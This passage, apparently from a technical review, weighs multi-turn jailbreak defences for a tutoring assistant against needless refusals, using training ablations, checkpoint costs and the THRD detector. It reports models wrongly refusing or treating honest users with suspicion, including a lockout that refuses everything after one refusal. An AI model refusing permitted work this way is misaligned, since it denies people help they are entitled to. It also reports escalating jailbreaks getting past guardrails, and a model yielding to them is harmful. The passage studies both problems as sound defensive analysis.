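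In an ablation, Miah and colleagues removed the sensitive but harmless data from reinforcement learning and replaced the judge's three ratings with a single rating of harm, under which a refusal nearly always counts as safe. Refusals on PHTest rose from 7.0% to 36.7%, while X-Teaming's success rate fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. Either change could have caused most of the added refusals. To separate their effects, the researchers would need to train two more versions, each with only one of the changes.

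They report one result on harmless conversations of several turns, in which the model flagged signs of manipulation in almost no replies. In attacks, it flagged them in 4% of replies at turn 1 and 85% by turn 7. But the harmless conversations seem to have been ordinary, which makes this a much easier test than harmless conversations that resemble attacks.

### Choosing between saved versions of the model

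The last checkpoint in a training run is not necessarily the best. *X-Boundary* tested checkpoints every 100 steps and found that attack success fell and needless refusals rose as training continued. But stopping early doesn't always reduce needless refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* found that a small Qwen model's probability of refusing normal prompts reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of safety training. The developer therefore has to measure both attack success and needless refusals at each checkpoint.

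Let $q$ be the share of users who are hostile, $g$ the rate at which a checkpoint gives way to them, and $w$ the rate at which it is suspicious of harmless users. If giving way costs $C_g$ and wrongful suspicion costs $C_w$, the average cost per conversation is

$$q\,g\,C_g+(1-q)\,w\,C_w$$

Suppose the tutor's developer decides that writing a student's essay is 20 times as bad as treating an honest student with suspicion, so $C_g=20$ and $C_w=1$. The table gives the weighted error total per 1,000 conversations for each of three checkpoints.

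| Checkpoint | Gives way | Wrongly suspicious | Cost, 0.1% hostile | Cost, 2% hostile | Cost, 20% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 2% | **26** | 140 | 1,216 |
| B | 12% | 5% | 52 | **97** | 520 |
| C | 5% | 15% | 151 | 167 | **320** |

Checkpoint A is the best choice when fewer than about 0.8% of users are hostile, C when more than about 6.7% are, and B in between. A school that sets take-home essays may therefore need a different checkpoint from one that uses the assistant only for revision. The choice depends just as much on how bad each kind of error is. If giving way were 1,000 times as bad as wrongful suspicion, as it might be for a weapons question, B would become a better choice than A when about one user in 6,000 was hostile, and C would become a better choice than B at about one in 700.

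Any single score that combines the two error rates makes assumptions about how common hostile users are and how bad each error is. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* weights the two rates equally, which amounts to assuming that half of all users are hostile and that both errors are equally bad. Hostile users are rare in most products, so this weighting will usually favour too much caution unless giving way is far worse than unwarranted suspicion.

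The same calculation works for training settings. Moving from the mildest to the strictest setting of the single-turn *TRACE* lowered attack success by 7.7 percentage points and raised refusals of safe prompts by 35.4. If a successful attack is counted as 20 times as bad as a needless refusal, the strictest setting is better than the mildest only when more than about 19% of users are hostile. This somewhat overstates the harm of the strictest setting, because XSTest prompts sound harmful and most users' requests don't. The mildest setting was clearly better than W-DOOR, with about the same rate of needless refusal and roughly half the attack success rate.

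### Moving some of the caution out of the model

A separate check lets the developer release a less suspicious model and adjust the caution later without retraining. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, published in June, describe one that needs no training at all. Prompted language models rate the latest message from 1 to 5, judge whether the history looks malicious, and judge whether the last reply might help somebody do harm. The system combines these as

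$$F=R+\Big(1-\frac{R-1}{4}\Big)\,\Omega$$

where $R$ is the rating of the latest message and $\Omega$ is larger if the previous turn's checks found a problem. The history counts fully when the message looks innocent ($R=1$) and not at all when it is plainly harmful ($R=5$). With a score up to 2 the model answers normally, between 2 and 3.5 it answers under safety instructions, and above 3.5 it refuses.

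X-Teaming's success rate against Llama 3 8B fell from 86.7% to 1.6%, while refusals on XSTest rose from 16.0% to 18.8%. On a Qwen model, the success rate fell from 100% to 4.0% and refusals rose from 9.6% to 12.4%. However, tests with single prompts can't reveal a problem that would arise in long harmless conversations. The system adds a penalty when scores haven't fallen for three turns. As the formula is written, this includes scores that stay the same, so an honest student with a steady score of 2 would start getting restricted answers.

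The other feature is a lockout, in which the system refuses everything else in the conversation after one refusal. If it wrongly refused 0.5% of harmless messages, about 18% of honest students would be locked out at some point in a 40-turn conversation, and nearly 10% of all replies would be refusals. Those students would have no chance to explain themselves, although explanations restored help in *Useless but Safe?*. The lockout did lower X-Teaming's success rate from 5.2% to 1.6%, so it may be worthwhile for questions about weapons but not for essays. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too conservative for general use.

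The checks took about 15 seconds per turn with the Qwen model and 22 with Llama on a single graphics card, or 10 to 15 minutes over a 40-turn session. Reading the history took most of that time, and a longer history would probably take longer. The published formula uses the history verdict from the previous turn, so a developer might be able to run that check while the user reads and types, which would leave a delay of three or four seconds. Reasoning inside a trained model also takes time. Miah and colleagues' model wrote an average of 251 extra tokens on each harmless turn, which would take about five seconds at 50 tokens per second.

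*THRD* avoids training partly because, it claims, retraining often makes models less useful. Supervised fine-tuning on SafeMTData did lower Llama 3 8B's programming score from 59.2 to 54.3. But *X-Boundary* raised that score slightly and lowered general knowledge by only 0.4 points, compared with 1.5 points for *THRD* on the same model. Miah and colleagues' training lowered school mathematics from 81.1 to 79.6 but raised a test of difficult reasoning from 61.5 to 68.2. So the claim holds for only some training methods. *THRD* doesn't test it, because it compares itself only with two other defences that need no training. One of them, SAGE, refused 99.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts on Llama, so avoiding training doesn't guarantee few false alarms.

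*Alignment Is Local* (2026) tested newer models as agents that operate a computer through its screen. An external guardrail lowered the attack success rate on separate requests from 40.1% to 14.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 33.7% to 23.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, with at most 2.2% of harmless requests refused. With the guardrail in place, attacks that escalated over four turns had success rates about 20 percentage points higher than attacks made in separate requests. A guardrail that looks accurate on separate requests may therefore also need training or testing on conversations.

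The tutor's developer could pair a check with checkpoint A, which gives way in 30% of pressured conversations and is suspicious in 2% of harmless ones. If the check catches 80% of those failures and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless conversations, the combination gives way in 6% and is suspicious in about 3%, both lower than checkpoint B's rates. With 2% hostile users and the same weights on the two kinds of error, the check has to catch at least 44% of A's failures for the pair to be better than B alone. The developer has to measure this catch rate on conversations where A gives way, because a check that catches 80% of all attacks may mostly catch attacks that A would have resisted anyway.
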